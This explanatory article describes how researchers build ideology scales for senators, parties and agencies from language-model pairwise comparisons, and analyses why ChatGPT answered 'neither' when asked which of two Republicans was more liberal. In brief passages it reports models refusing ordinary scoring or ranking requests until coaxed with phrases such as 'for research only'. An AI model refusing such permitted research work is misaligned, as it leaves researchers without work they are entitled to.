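# Asking language models which of two politicians is more liberal: how the wording changes the answer

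## How a language model's comparisons become an ideological scale

Political scientists often place politicians on a line that runs from liberal (left-wing, in American usage) to conservative (right-wing). A place on a scale like this is a *latent position*, meaning that nobody can observe it directly and researchers have to estimate it. They do this by looking for a position that would account for what they can observe, such as a politician's votes, speeches and donations.

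Since 2023 several teams have estimated politicians' latent positions with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. They ask it which politician in each possible pair is more liberal (or more conservative), then turn the answers into one score per politician. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) did this for the US Senate in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*.

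### Latent positions and DW-NOMINATE

One number leaves out most of what a politician stands for, but it is useful because researchers can combine it with other data. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (Wu, 2025), a later paper by the Senate study's first author, gives the example of research on how well lawmakers represent their constituents. Numbers also let researchers track change. *NOMINATE and American Political Development* (Everson, Valelly and colleagues, 2016) argues that Americans can say their parties have moved steadily apart since the 1970s, and by how much, because scholars have a measure that covers the whole period.

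That measure is DW-NOMINATE, the standard scale for the US Congress, which the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed from the 1980s on. It is based on roll-call votes, which record how each member voted. Voteview's *About the project*, a page by the team that maintains the scores, compares the result to a road map on which legislators with more similar voting records are closer together.

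The method assumes that each legislator has an ideal point on a line, the outcome he or she would like best. Each vote has two locations on the same line, one for "yea" and one for "nay", and a legislator will probably choose the nearer one. Everson and colleagues illustrate this with a legislature of three members and two votes. They shift members and votes along the line by hand until each member is close to the sides he or she took. Member A ends up on the left, B in the middle and C on the right, so on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), A would score close to −1, B about 0 and C close to +1. Nobody could do this by hand for a real Congress, so a computer searches for the locations that make the recorded votes most probable. The full map has two dimensions, and scholars read the first as liberal versus conservative.

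Votes are an imperfect measure of ideology, though. Bernie Sanders sits closer to the centre on DW-NOMINATE than his reputation as one of the most left-wing senators would suggest, because he occasionally votes against the Democrats. Parties also influence the scores, and *Do the coordinates represent ideology?*, an online guide to DW-NOMINATE, describes "ideal point" as a more neutral term than "ideology score". Nor can votes be used to scale politicians on issues that Congress doesn't vote on. Wu and colleagues give the example of gun control, which has no roll-call votes in most sessions. They turned to a language model because its training text includes news stories, speeches and commentary, which cover much that the voting record leaves out.

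### Why researchers ask about pairs

When Wu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rank all the senators from most liberal to most conservative, it sometimes returned only part of the list, gave inconsistent lists when they repeated the request, or refused. Even a complete and consistent ranking would show only the senators' order, so the third and fourth senators might be ideologically almost identical or far apart.

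So they used *pairwise comparisons*, which are questions about which of two items has more of some quality. Their questions began "Based on past voting records and statements, which senator is more liberal" and then gave two names, each with a party and a state. For two Republicans, they asked which was more conservative, because ChatGPT often replied that neither of two conservative Republicans was "more liberal". ChatGPT usually answered with a paragraph, so they used a second prompt to extract the name.

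A list of *n* items makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of *n*. The team's list for the 116th Congress (January 2019 to January 2021) had 102 senators, which makes 5,151 pairs. The team went through every pair three times.

An alternative is to ask the model for scores directly. In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, O'Hagan and Schein (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a list of senators from an earlier Congress and asked it to score each one, with negative numbers for left and positive for right. This worked, but the model often refused unless they added coaxing phrases to the prompt (the task is subjective, the answers are for research only). They also shuffled the list many times and averaged the results, because a senator's score could depend on who came earlier in the list.

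O'Hagan and Schein's direct scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.97, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and Wu and colleagues' pairwise scores at 0.967. Both figures look better than they should, because any method that separates Democrats from Republicans will get a high correlation across the whole Senate. Agreement was weaker within parties. The pairwise scores correlated at 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans, and the direct scores at 0.83 in one party and 0.72 in the other. The two studies cover different Congresses, so these numbers can't show which approach is better. O'Hagan and Schein describe the pairwise method as trading flexibility and scalability for reliability.

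Evidence from texts is more direct, and it only partly favours pairwise comparison. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of scoring political texts, including campaign advertisements that human judges had already compared for negativity. When they asked for a score from 1 to 9, the answers clustered on a few numbers. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Pairwise comparisons produced better measurements than these raw scores, but direct scoring did better still when the researchers averaged all nine possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each, instead of taking the most likely one.

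Researchers still use pairwise comparison. Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping (A)Ideology*, asked GPT-3.5 which party in each pair of European parties was "more right-wing", and Wu's 2025 paper applied the method to 123 US federal agencies. In 2026 Denney and DiGiuseppe, in *JEV versus LLMs*, re-ran the European party comparisons with newer models, including GPT-6 Luna. The main drawback is the number of questions. The 291 parties in one of the 2019 samples make 42,195 pairs, according to the *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*. For collections of texts, Denney and DiGiuseppe say that pairwise comparison takes about 20 times as many calls to the model as rating each text once. But calls have become very cheap. At the batch price they list for GPT-6 Luna on the party comparisons, 5,151 short answers would cost about four cents.

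### From wins and losses to scores

A pile of answers of the form "Markey is more liberal than Booker" is not yet a scale. The usual way to make it one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that treats each comparison as a match with a winner and a loser. It gives each item *i* a score, λᵢ, and assumes that the scores determine the odds of winning:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1 - p} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j$$

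Here *p* is the probability that *i* beats *j*, so the fraction on the left is the odds of that result. Its natural logarithm, the log-odds, equals the difference between the two scores.

Suppose senator A beats senator B in 9 comparisons out of 10. The odds are 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.2, so A's score should be about 2.2 higher than B's. If each had won five, the odds would be 1 to 1, and their scores should be equal because ln 1 is zero.

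If B beats another senator, C, 3 times out of 4, B's score is ln 3, or about 1.1, above C's. A's score must then be about 3.3 above C's, which corresponds to odds of 27 to 1, so A should beat C about 96% of the time even if nobody has compared the two. Real results don't fit together this neatly. A may beat C less often than the other results imply, so the software searches for the scores that make all the observed results together most probable.

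The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. Researchers therefore have to choose the zero point. Wu and colleagues measured everyone relative to Senator Lisa Murkowski, then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1.

Wins and losses can yield distances between senators because some of the answers don't fit a single order. If a language model always answered according to one order of all 102 senators, its answers would contain only that order. The plain formula would also break down, since 10 wins out of 10 means odds of 10 to 0, and the estimated scores would move apart without limit. (Wu and colleagues used a bias-reduced estimation, which keeps the scores finite.) Information about distance therefore comes mostly from close pairs, where the answers vary, and in a polarized Senate most close pairs are members of the same party. A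 method that loses the answers to these pairs, or records them as ties, loses a disproportionate amount of that information.

Researchers can choose what counts as "winning" a comparison, as long as they use the same definition throughout. In the 2023 study the winner was the more conservative senator, so that conservatives got high scores and appeared on the right of the graph. In Wu's 2025 formula the winner is the more liberal agency. Swapping wins and losses turns odds of 9 to 1 into 1 to 9, which changes the difference in scores from ln(9), about 2.2, to ln(1/9), about −2.2. Every difference keeps its size but changes sign, so the scale is reversed and otherwise unchanged.

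Researchers choose which senator to record as the winner after the language model has answered, so the choice can't affect the answer. For most of their pairs, Wu and colleagues asked "which senator is more liberal" and counted each answer as a win for the other senator.

### Reversing the question and swapping the order

The question is part of the model's input, so changing it can change the model's answer. Two such changes are easy to confuse. *Reversing the question* replaces the adjective with its opposite, so the other item becomes the right answer. An *order swap* keeps the adjective but changes which item comes first, so the right answer stays the same.

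Ed Markey and Cory Booker, both Democrats, can serve as the example. When Wu and colleagues asked which of them was more liberal, ChatGPT chose Markey. Suppose that this is right. The four possible questions and their answers are then:

| Question | Change from the first question | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more liberal: Markey or Booker? | None | Markey |
| Which is more liberal: Booker or Markey? | Order swap | Markey |
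| Which is more conservative: Markey or Booker? | Reversal | Booker |
| Which is more conservative: Booker or Markey? | Both | Booker |

Swapping the order of the names and reversing the adjective catch different faults. If a model always picks the first name it reads, the order swap changes its answer from Markey to Booker when the answer should stay the same. A model that always picks the more famous senator and ignores the adjective passes the order swap, because it gives the same name both times. Only the reversal exposes this fault, because the model then calls the same person both more liberal and more conservative.

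Making both changes at once is a poor test because a model that always picks the first name would look consistent. It would answer "Markey" to the first question in the table and "Booker" to the last.

Researchers commonly guard against order effects. Licht and colleagues presented their pairs in different orders and averaged the results. Di Leo and colleagues tested the order of the parties and the framing of the task separately, and found that neither changed their scores much. Even a good check on order doesn't show what reversing the question would do.

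Wu and colleagues pooled answers to "which is more liberal?" and "which is more conservative?" Anyone who does this assumes that the two questions have opposite answers for every pair of politicians. In the Bradley-Terry model, this means that one set of scores must fit the answers to both questions, with only the sign changed. The assumption is almost trivial if politicians really are points on a line. Of two senators at +0.4 and +0.8 on a scale like DW-NOMINATE's, the one at +0.4 is nearer the liberal end and so is more liberal, although both are conservatives.

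Wu and colleagues tested the assumption for pairs of one Democrat and one Republican. They asked about those pairs again with "more conservative" in place of "more liberal", and the two scales correlated at 0.997. Reversing the question mattered no more for these pairs than repeating it, since the lowest correlation between any two of their three runs with identical wording was also 0.997. But these are the easiest pairs in the Senate, because the party labels in the question almost determine the answer. When both senators come from the same party, the labels don't help, and the adjective may name a political camp that neither belongs to.

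## What happened when ChatGPT was asked which of two Republicans was more liberal

Wu and colleagues mention the "neither" replies in the Methods section of the senator study to explain why they changed their wording. Their account is short because they were building a scale and didn't set up an experiment on the replies. They posted the first version of the paper in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and revised it in September. On their research centre's website, they call it a "working study".

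### Which pairs got which question

The Senate has 100 seats, but the list has 102 names because two seats changed hands during the 116th Congress. Kelly Loeffler replaced Johnny Isakson, a fellow Republican, and the Democrat Mark Kelly replaced the Republican Martha McSally. The list therefore includes 54 Republicans, 46 Democrats and two independents, Bernie Sanders and Angus King, who sit with the Democrats.

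Besides the ideology scale, Wu and colleagues built scales for abortion and gun control, for which they worded the questions differently. In the table, the independents count as Democrats.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Ideology | Abortion | Gun control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Democrats | 1,128 | more liberal | more pro-choice | more likely to support gun control |
| One from each party | 2,592 | more liberal | more pro-choice | more likely to support gun control |
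| Two Republicans | 1,431 | more conservative | more pro-life | more likely to support gun control |

Three runs through the 5,151 pairs took 15,453 questions, and 4,293 of them were about two Republicans. The switch to "more conservative" therefore affected 28% of the pairs.

The model was ChatGPT-3.5, run at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Close to 0, the model nearly always produces its most probable answer. At 1, it draws each word according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Di Leo and colleagues, who applied the method to European parties, removed most of this variation by setting the temperature to 0.2, asking every question seven times and keeping the most common answer.

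### The "neither" replies

ChatGPT's "neither" replies about pairs of conservative Republicans are a different problem from the refusals Wu and colleagues got when they asked for a ranking of the whole Senate, because "neither" is a claim about both senators. The replies also don't seem to come from ignorance, since the model could choose between the two senators once the adjective changed.

On a line from liberal to conservative, though, the two answers conflict. If Ted Cruz is more conservative than John Cornyn, the other Republican senator from Texas, then Cornyn is more liberal than Cruz. "Neither is more liberal" could be right only if both men were at the same point, and then neither would be more conservative either.

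Wu and colleagues call the behaviour a quirk and take it as a sign that the model cannot "reason" about politics. They have a point, because inferring "Cornyn is more liberal" from "Cruz is more conservative" requires no knowledge of politics. They also argue that ChatGPT combines information from many sources instead of reciting an existing scale, so they are criticizing how the model uses its information, not how much it has.

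I would be too quick, however, to infer a failure of reasoning from the reply alone.

A person might say that neither Cruz nor Cornyn is liberal while knowing which of them is further to the right. That person would have interpreted the question differently from the researchers, but reasoned correctly under that interpretation. Comparing answers to both wordings for the same pairs would help here, but Wu and colleagues don't publish such a comparison for Republicans.

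The researchers couldn't drop the Republican pairs. Each Republican on the list is compared with 48 Democrats and independents and 53 fellow Republicans. If ChatGPT always picks the Democrat or independent as more liberal, every Republican has the same record in the first 48 comparisons, and only the other 53 can distinguish Cruz from Cornyn.

Changing the question recovered those answers, but it also meant that Democrats and Republicans were ordered using different wordings. This could distort the distances between politicians even if every answer is sensible. For example, two neighbouring Democrats might be as far apart in reality as two neighbouring Republicans. If ChatGPT gives the same answer three times in four when asked who is "more liberal" and nine times in ten when asked who is "more conservative", the Bradley-Terry model will put the Democrats 1.1 apart and the Republicans 2.2.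 Nobody knows whether the two wordings differed in this way, because the team checked the effect of reversing the question only on pairs from opposite parties.

### What the 2023 study doesn't report

Wu and colleagues say that the "neither" replies came "often" but give no figure. Most Republican pairs may have produced one, or a smaller group of pairs may have produced them repeatedly. At a temperature of 1, a pair might also get "neither" on one run and a name on the next.

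They don't say which Republicans were affected either. They describe conservative Republicans, but they changed the wording for all 54, including Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, two of the most moderate. It would be useful to know whether ChatGPT could pick the more liberal of those two. If it could, the replies probably depended on how conservative the senators were. Otherwise, the party label in the question might have been enough to cause them.

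The largest gap in the evidence is that Wu and colleagues report no test of "more conservative" on the 1,128 pairs of two Democrats. A reply that neither Ed Markey nor Cory Booker was more conservative would suggest that ChatGPT fails whenever the adjective is associated with the other party. If it picked Booker without difficulty, the explanation would have to involve the word "liberal" or the way people write about Republicans.

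### The abortion and gun-control questions

The wording of the abortion question changed in the same way as that of the ideology question. Wu and colleagues asked which senator was "more pro-choice", meaning more in favour of legal abortion, unless both were Republicans, in which case they asked which was "more pro-life", the usual American term for opposition to abortion. As with "liberal" and "conservative", the two sides use these terms for themselves, and few Republican senators would accept the label "pro-choice".

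The team asked ChatGPT which politician was "more likely to support gun control" for every pair, even when both were Republicans. They could instead have asked which of two Republicans was more likely to support gun rights.

That phrase compares likelihoods, so the question has a sensible answer even if neither senator supports gun control. If one senator has a 2% chance of backing a gun-control bill and the other has a 1% chance, the first is more likely to support it, although both will almost certainly vote no.

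There is only weak evidence that the phrasing prevented "neither" replies, because the gun-control question differs from the other two in topic as well as grammar, and the study doesn't compare two phrasings on the same topic. Wu and colleagues found that their issue scales predicted interest-group ratings and senators' votes better than ideology alone, so the answers contained information about gun policy. But a scale for the whole Senate could predict these better than ideology alone even if a fair number of Republican pairs had gone unanswered.

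### One wording for 123 federal agencies

Wu used the method again in 2025, this time without changing the adjective, to study whether federal agencies with a liberal reputation were more likely to lose staff in that year's layoffs. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration initiative, coordinated the layoffs across the government. The outcome might have influenced experts questioned afterwards, so Wu used language models released before the layoffs began.

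The 123 agencies make 7,503 pairs. Wu asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4 about each pair three times, for a total of 67,527 comparisons. Every comparison used the question "Which agency is perceived to be more liberal" followed by the two agencies' names.

Many of these pairs had the same mismatch that caused problems in 2023. On the scale built from Llama's answers, the five most conservative agencies included Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the Department of the Army and the Missile Defense Agency. These five form ten pairs, and for each one the models had to say which of two conservative agencies people see as more liberal.

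It isn't clear how often the models replied that neither agency was liberal. Wu let them answer freely and counted a tie as half a win for each agency, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports how many ties there were. Replies that neither agency was liberal could have been counted as ties, along with replies that the two were equally liberal.

The finished scale doesn't show whether the models answered every conservative pair. ICE and the Army could have tied every time they were compared and still received different scores, because each was also compared with 121 other agencies. The scale's good agreement with an earlier survey of federal executives doesn't show it either. That survey asked a different sort of question, which was whether an agency's policy views were liberal, conservative or neither. "Neither" is a natural answer there for an agency in the middle, but ChatGPT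 used it in replies about Republican senators who were well to one side.

Even a count of zero ties would be hard to interpret, because the models had changed since 2023 and agencies have no party label. The phrase "is perceived to be" also makes the question about what people think of an agency rather than what it is. A model can answer that people see the Army as slightly more liberal than ICE without calling the Army liberal.

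Wu used a similar phrase for a second scale, which measured how far people see each agency as a "knowledge institution", one that produces, spreads or legitimizes knowledge. Wu asked which agency was "more likely to be perceived" as doing this or as supporting such institutions. As with gun control, the wording allows a comparison even between two agencies that hardly fit the description.

All three models have downloadable weights, so other researchers can recover the missing count by running the same comparisons and looking at the replies. Wu emphasizes that the comparisons can be reproduced, and objects that an earlier study of agencies can't be because it used an unknown version of GPT-4.

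### No rerun on current models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the senator test on a model from 2025 or 2026. Denney and DiGiuseppe's 2026 work with GPT-6 Luna repeated the comparisons of European parties but not those of senators. The "neither" replies are therefore evidence about ChatGPT in 2023, and current models may well answer the same question without trouble.

There may be unpublished evidence on other models. Wu wrote in 2025 that the senator study also used two Llama models of different sizes, but the September 2023 version covers only ChatGPT. Llama's replies about pairs of Republicans would show whether the problem was limited to ChatGPT.

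The closest published test of reversing the question is in the European study. Di Leo and colleagues normally asked GPT-3.5 for the more right-wing party in each pair, even when both parties were on the left. As a check, they asked for the most left-wing party instead and built a second set of scales. The two sets of scales had correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 across 25 combinations of year and data source.

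The paper treats this as reassuring, and the scales do broadly agree. But reversing the adjective affected the scores more than the other changes tested. Switching the order of the parties in half of the pairs produced correlations with the original scales of between 0.91 and 0.96, and raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 produced correlations of at least 0.978. Switching the order in every pair might have had a larger effect.

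GPT-3.5 had to answer "Party 1" or "Party 2" in these tests, so the researchers could not see whether it would otherwise have said that neither of two left-wing parties was right-wing.

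## Does "more liberal" presuppose that someone is liberal?

Wu and colleagues report that ChatGPT would answer "neither" when asked which senator was more liberal, on the grounds that both were conservative Republicans. This sounds more like an objection to the question than a claim that the senators were tied. People object in this way when a question rests on a mistake.

Philosophers call this presupposition failure. The reply treats the question as if it presupposed something false, but when both senators are conservative, "which senator is more liberal?" does so only if it takes for granted that at least one of them is liberal.

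### How a presupposition fails

A *presupposition* is an assumption behind a sentence or question, as opposed to what is being asserted or asked. The logician Gottlob Frege described the idea in his 1892 essay "On Sense and Reference", where he pointed out that a sentence and its negation can have the same presupposition.

The classic example of presupposition is "The king of France is wise", which the philosopher P. F. Strawson discussed in his 1950 paper "On Referring". France has no king, and "The king of France is not wise" takes one for granted too. Strawson concluded that the question of whether the original sentence is true or false doesn't arise. Under the definition he then gave in a 1952 textbook, one statement presupposes another if the second has to be true for the first to be either true or false. If the second is false, that is a *presupposition failure*.

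Questions can fail in the same way. Anyone who answers yes or no to "Is the king of France wise?" accepts that France has a king, so the right reply is that it doesn't. The direct answers to a "which" question are names. Anyone who answers "Which of the twins broke the window?" by naming either twin accepts that one of them broke it. If a neighbour did it, the correct reply is "neither".

Asking which of two senators is more liberal might presuppose that one is more liberal than the other. It might also presuppose that at least one of them is liberal. These assumptions need separate treatment because one conservative can be more liberal than another even though neither is liberal.

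### Does one of the two have to be more liberal?

Yes, anyone who answers "Cornyn" or "Cruz" accepts that one is more liberal than the other. But this is true of almost any two politicians, because exact ties are unlikely.

The assumption that one senator is more liberal than the other might be false if their records pointed in different directions, since people can be liberal on some issues and not on others. On the scales that Wu and colleagues built, Bernie Sanders was the most liberal senator overall but only in the middle of the Democrats on gun control. Pat Toomey was in the middle of the Republicans overall but was the Republican most supportive of gun control. If one senator is more liberal on guns and the other on immigration, a careful person could say that neither is more liberal overall.

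If two politicians were tied or had mixed records, it would be just as hard to say which was more conservative as which was more liberal. But ChatGPT could choose between Republicans once the adjective changed, so ties and mixed records can't explain many of its replies.

### Does either of them have to be liberal?

This assumption is the doubtful one. Linguists have a theory that bears on it directly, called *degree semantics*, in which an adjective such as "tall" relates a thing to a degree, meaning a point on a scale. In the notation of *Logical Inferences with Comparatives and Generalized Quantifiers* (2020), tall(*x*, δ) means that *x* is at least as tall as δ. "John is tall" then becomes

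$$\exists\delta\,\big(\text{tall}(\text{john},\delta)\land \delta>\theta\big)$$

and "John is taller than Bob" becomes

$$\exists\delta\,\big(\text{tall}(\text{john},\delta)\land \neg\,\text{tall}(\text{bob},\delta)\big)$$

The first formula means that John reaches some height above θ, the threshold for counting as tall. This threshold depends on the context, since a tall jockey may be short for a basketball player. The second formula doesn't contain θ and means that John reaches some height that Bob doesn't. *Implementing a Logical Inference System for Japanese Comparatives* (2025) analyses "heavier" in the same way.

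Suppose John is 165 cm tall, Bob is 160 cm, and the threshold for being tall is 180 cm. John reaches 163 cm and Bob doesn't, so John is taller, although neither is tall.

The same reasoning works for two conservative senators at +0.4 and +0.8 on a scale like DW-NOMINATE's. The first is at least as close to the liberal end as +0.6 and the second isn't, so the first is more liberal even if a senator has to score 0 or lower to count as liberal.

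A simple test of whether English works like this is to add a clause that denies the supposed assumption. "John is taller than Bob, but both are short" makes sense. So does saying of Susan Collins and Tom Cotton, a much more conservative Republican, "Collins is more liberal than Cotton, but both are conservative". But "The king of France is wise, but France has no king" doesn't make sense, because the second half denies what the first half assumes.

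Some adjectives fail this test. "The shirt is dirtier than the jeans, but both are clean" sounds wrong, because any amount of dirt makes a thing dirty and the shirt must have some. "Dirty" is an *absolute adjective*, one whose scale has a fixed end that can serve as the threshold. With some absolute adjectives, the comparison also implies that the adjective applies to the second item. *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (2025) excludes absolute adjectives from its test sentences for this reason, giving the example that one can infer from "X is wetter than Y" that Y is wet.

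The presupposition diagnosis would be right if "liberal" were like "wet", and there is some evidence that it is. *Evaluativity across adjective and construction types* (Brasoveanu and Rett, 2017) describes a common test that uses the word "slightly". A towel can be slightly wet, but "slightly tall" is odd. "Slightly liberal" is fine, and American opinion surveys have long offered it as an answer. This suggests that "liberal" starts at a definite point, the political centre, and that conservatives are not liberal to any degree.

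The "but both" test is better evidence, however, because it tests the comparison itself, and in that test "liberal" behaves like "tall". Brasoveanu and Rett also mention that some linguists dispute the "slightly" test. On balance, the ordinary English meaning of "more liberal" doesn't require anyone to be liberal. When both senators are conservative, the question still has a correct direct answer, so this isn't presupposition failure in Strawson's sense.

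Adding "even" to a comparison can introduce the assumption. According to Bi's *Evaluativity in even-comparatives via presupposition accommodation* (2022), "Bill is even taller than John, but both are short" sounds wrong. Bi argues that "even" marks the comparison as surprising, and listeners look for the best reason why it would be. If they know nothing else, the best reason is that John is tall. The inference disappears if they already have a different reason. In one of Bi's examples, a girl is taller than her twin and "even taller" than an older sibling. Listeners would already expect the older sibling to be taller, so they don't have to assume that any of the children is tall.

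Wu and colleagues didn't use "even", but Bi's account shows that an assumption can come from a listener's attempt to make sense of the wording rather than from the comparison itself. Someone who hears "more liberal" used to compare two conservative senators may likewise wonder why the speaker didn't say "more conservative", and conclude that the speaker is mistaken about the senators' politics.

### When "taller" suggests "tall"

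The "but" in "but both are short" signals a contrast with something the listener might have expected. So "taller" could still suggest "tall" to some listeners without requiring it. Linguists call a reading of "A is more X than B" *evaluative* if it also conveys that A is X, or that both are.

Evaluative readings are easiest to see outside comparatives. "John is as short as Sue" conveys that both are short, while "John is as tall as Sue" leaves open whether either is tall. Similarly, "How short is John?" conveys that John is short, but "How tall is John?" is neutral about whether he is tall. The suggestion that someone is short can behave like a presupposition because it survives negation. For example, "John isn't as short as Sue" still conveys that Sue is short.

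Linguists give conflicting accounts of whether "shorter" belongs with these examples. Hénot-Mortier, in *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused* (2024), includes comparatives among the constructions in which negative adjectives such as "short" have evaluative readings, citing Manfred Bierwisch and Jessica Rett. But the paper's examples are all of the "as short as" and "how short" kind. Brasoveanu and Rett treat comparatives as an exception, because John can be shorter than Sue when both are tall. Rett therefore holds that comparatives aren't evaluative with either kind of adjective.

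The answer would matter less for "liberal" than for "short", because neither "liberal" nor "conservative" is obviously the negative member of the pair. The negative member is usually the more complex word or the one without a natural noun (English has "openness" but not "closedness"). Neither "liberal" nor "conservative" is obviously more complex, and both have ordinary nouns, "liberalism" and "conservatism".

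Brasoveanu and Rett ran experiments in which university students read a detective's report to a police chief, such as "Martha is stronger than Bertha", and the chief's conclusion that Martha was strong. The students rated how justified the conclusion was from −2 (not at all) to 2 (strongly). After exclusions, 42 students judged *relative adjectives* such as "strong", whose threshold depends on the context, and 48 judged absolute adjectives. Each student rated 64 items, for 5,760 ratings in total.

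The table gives approximate results for relative adjectives, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Detective's report | Chief's conclusion | Chance of a rating of 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Martha is strong | Martha is strong | 98–99% |
| Martha is stronger than Bertha | Martha is strong | About 40% |
| Martha is stronger than Bertha | Bertha is strong | Under 20% |

The 40% surprised the researchers, because linguists generally say that comparatives don't carry this inference. The inference was no more common with negative adjectives than with positive ones.

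Comparatives might be evaluative, or the students might have made up a threshold. They knew only that Martha was stronger than Bertha, and with only two people to compare, it is natural to call the stronger one strong and the other one not. A third experiment, with 43 students and 1,376 ratings, distinguished between these explanations by adding another person. The detective now reported that Maria was taller than Sophie and Sophie was taller than Joe. If "taller" always suggests "tall", the students should have accepted that both Maria and Sophie were tall. If they were using the other people as the threshold, only Maria should clearly have qualified.

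The students were much more willing to accept that Maria was tall than that Sophie was, and they gave Sophie about the same ratings as people in "as tall as" reports. Brasoveanu and Rett conclude that the students inferred a threshold for "tall" from the comparison because the story didn't give one.

This makes evaluative readings a poor explanation of the "neither" replies. ChatGPT did have a threshold, since its training text contains a lot of information about who counts as a liberal in American politics. And if it had considered only the two senators in the question, like the students, the question should have been easy, because Collins would have counted as the liberal one and Cotton would not.

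The experiments show that simply naming the more liberal politician can mislead readers, although none of the test sentences was about politics. A reader who knew nothing about John Cornyn and was told only that Cornyn was more liberal than Ted Cruz might well conclude that Cornyn was a liberal. People who know the senators would be less likely to make this mistake.

### What language models infer from a comparison

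The closest test on a language model is in *Pre-trained Language Models' Interpretation of Evaluativity Implicature* (Cong, 2022). Cong tested two models, including GPT-3, from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT. Cong gave each model the detective's reports, asked what the police chief could conclude, and measured how close in meaning each reply was to the plain sentence, such as "Maria is tall".

GPT-3's replies were most similar to "Maria is tall" when the report was "Maria is tall", less similar when it was "Maria is as tall as Sophie", and least similar when it was "Maria is taller than Sophie". GPT-3 therefore seemed least inclined to infer that anyone was tall when the report used the comparative. The measure is rough, as Cong acknowledges, because a reply can follow from the report without resembling the target sentence. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that models in this family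 generally take "more X" to imply "X".

Hénot-Mortier tested a related inference, from "not tall" to "short", by comparing pairs such as "He is not tall. She too is short" and "He is not short. She too is tall". The comparison uses *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word, which is higher for less expected words. The word "too" makes sense only if the first sentence has put the man in the same category as the woman. People find this easier in the first case because they take "not tall" to mean "fairly short" more readily than they take "not short" to mean "fairly tall".

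Hénot-Mortier tested GPT-2, XLNet, BERT and RoBERTa on 107 pairs of opposites. All except RoBERTa showed the human pattern. But further tests, including some on how the models represent opposites internally, didn't give the expected results, and Hénot-Mortier doubts that such models have an abstract concept of opposites.

This could matter for questions about senators, because a model that treats "liberal" and "conservative" as two loosely related words, rather than as opposite directions on one line, might be able to tell which senator is more liberal but not which is more conservative, or vice versa. However, the study doesn't test comparatives, and its models are much older and smaller than ChatGPT, so it supports this explanation only as a possibility.

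### "Liberal" as the name of a camp

"Liberal" and "conservative", unlike "tall", are also nouns, and nouns are hard to use in comparisons. "This bird is more duck-like than that one" is fine, but "This bird is more a duck than that one" is strange. One explanation is that people decide whether something is a duck by its overall resemblance to a typical duck, which normally gives a yes or no, whereas adjectives name properties that people can measure. Nouns for social categories are somewhere between adjectives and nouns like "duck", so "more a composer than" sounds better than "more a pine than".

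If ChatGPT took "liberal" as the name of a group, the question would have resembled "Which of these two French films is more Italian?" That question has an answer if, for example, one film has a Roman setting and an Italian cast, but "neither, they're both French" is also a natural reply. "Italian", like "liberal", is both an adjective and a noun, and it can mean either that something belongs to a category or that it has certain features to some degree.

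The abortion question fits this explanation. "Pro-choice" is even less like a measurement than "liberal" is, and Wu and colleagues say that ChatGPT often wouldn't compare two Republicans when asked which was more "pro-choice". It often compared them only when asked which was more "pro-life".

In English, "liberal" mostly works like an ordinary adjective. A senator can be very liberal, liberal on trade, or liberal except on guns. Like "healthy", the word depends on several things at once and is easy to use in comparisons.

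ChatGPT's answers also show that "liberal" wasn't simply another word for "Democrat". The finished scale put Joe Manchin, a Democrat, to the right of Susan Collins, a Republican. This couldn't have happened if ChatGPT had named the Democrat as more liberal in every pair with one senator from each party. Over three runs, each Democrat would have won at least 162 comparisons, three against each of the 54 Republicans. No Republican could have won more than 159, three against each of the 53 others. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry order follows the number of wins, so every Democrat would have been to the left of every Republican. ChatGPT must therefore have sometimes called a Republican more liberal than a Democrat, or at least failed to choose.

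It could still have treated "liberal" as a category based on a politician's views rather than party membership. Collins and Manchin are near the border of that category, and Cruz and Cornyn are well outside it.

### What could lie behind a "neither" reply

The reply could reflect a mistake about what "more liberal" means. ChatGPT may have treated "A is more liberal than B" as true only if A is liberal, just as "A is wetter than B" is true only if A is wet. In that case, it should also have rejected "Cornyn is more liberal than Cruz." If it made this mistake with comparatives in general, it should also have had trouble applying "taller" to two short men. Cong's results make a general mistake unlikely, but not a mistake confined to political words.

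The answer "neither" could instead be a cooperative objection. ChatGPT may have been able to order the senators but avoided an answer that might suggest that one of them was a liberal. Human raters helped train it by ranking its replies, and they may have preferred replies that corrected a questioner who seemed confused. But a helpful person would usually correct the questioner and also answer the question, for example by saying "Both are conservative, but Cornyn is a little less so." Someone who says only "neither" leaves the question unanswered, and the questioner may not have thought that either senator was a liberal.

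Finally, ChatGPT may have answered whether either senator is a liberal, not which one is more liberal. Children do something similar. Brasoveanu and Rett recount a puzzle that the psychologist Jean Piaget gave to children in the 1920s: Edith is fairer than Suzanne, and Edith is darker than Lili, so who has the darkest hair? The answer is Suzanne. Piaget found that children reasoned as if Edith and Suzanne were both fair, and Edith and Lili both dark. They therefore took Suzanne to be fair, Lili dark and Edith in between, which reverses the correct order. Piaget described this as replacing a judgment about a relation with a judgment about membership.

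In a similar puzzle from the 1960s, Dick was shorter than Tom and taller than John. Many children decided there must be two Dicks, a short one and a tall one.

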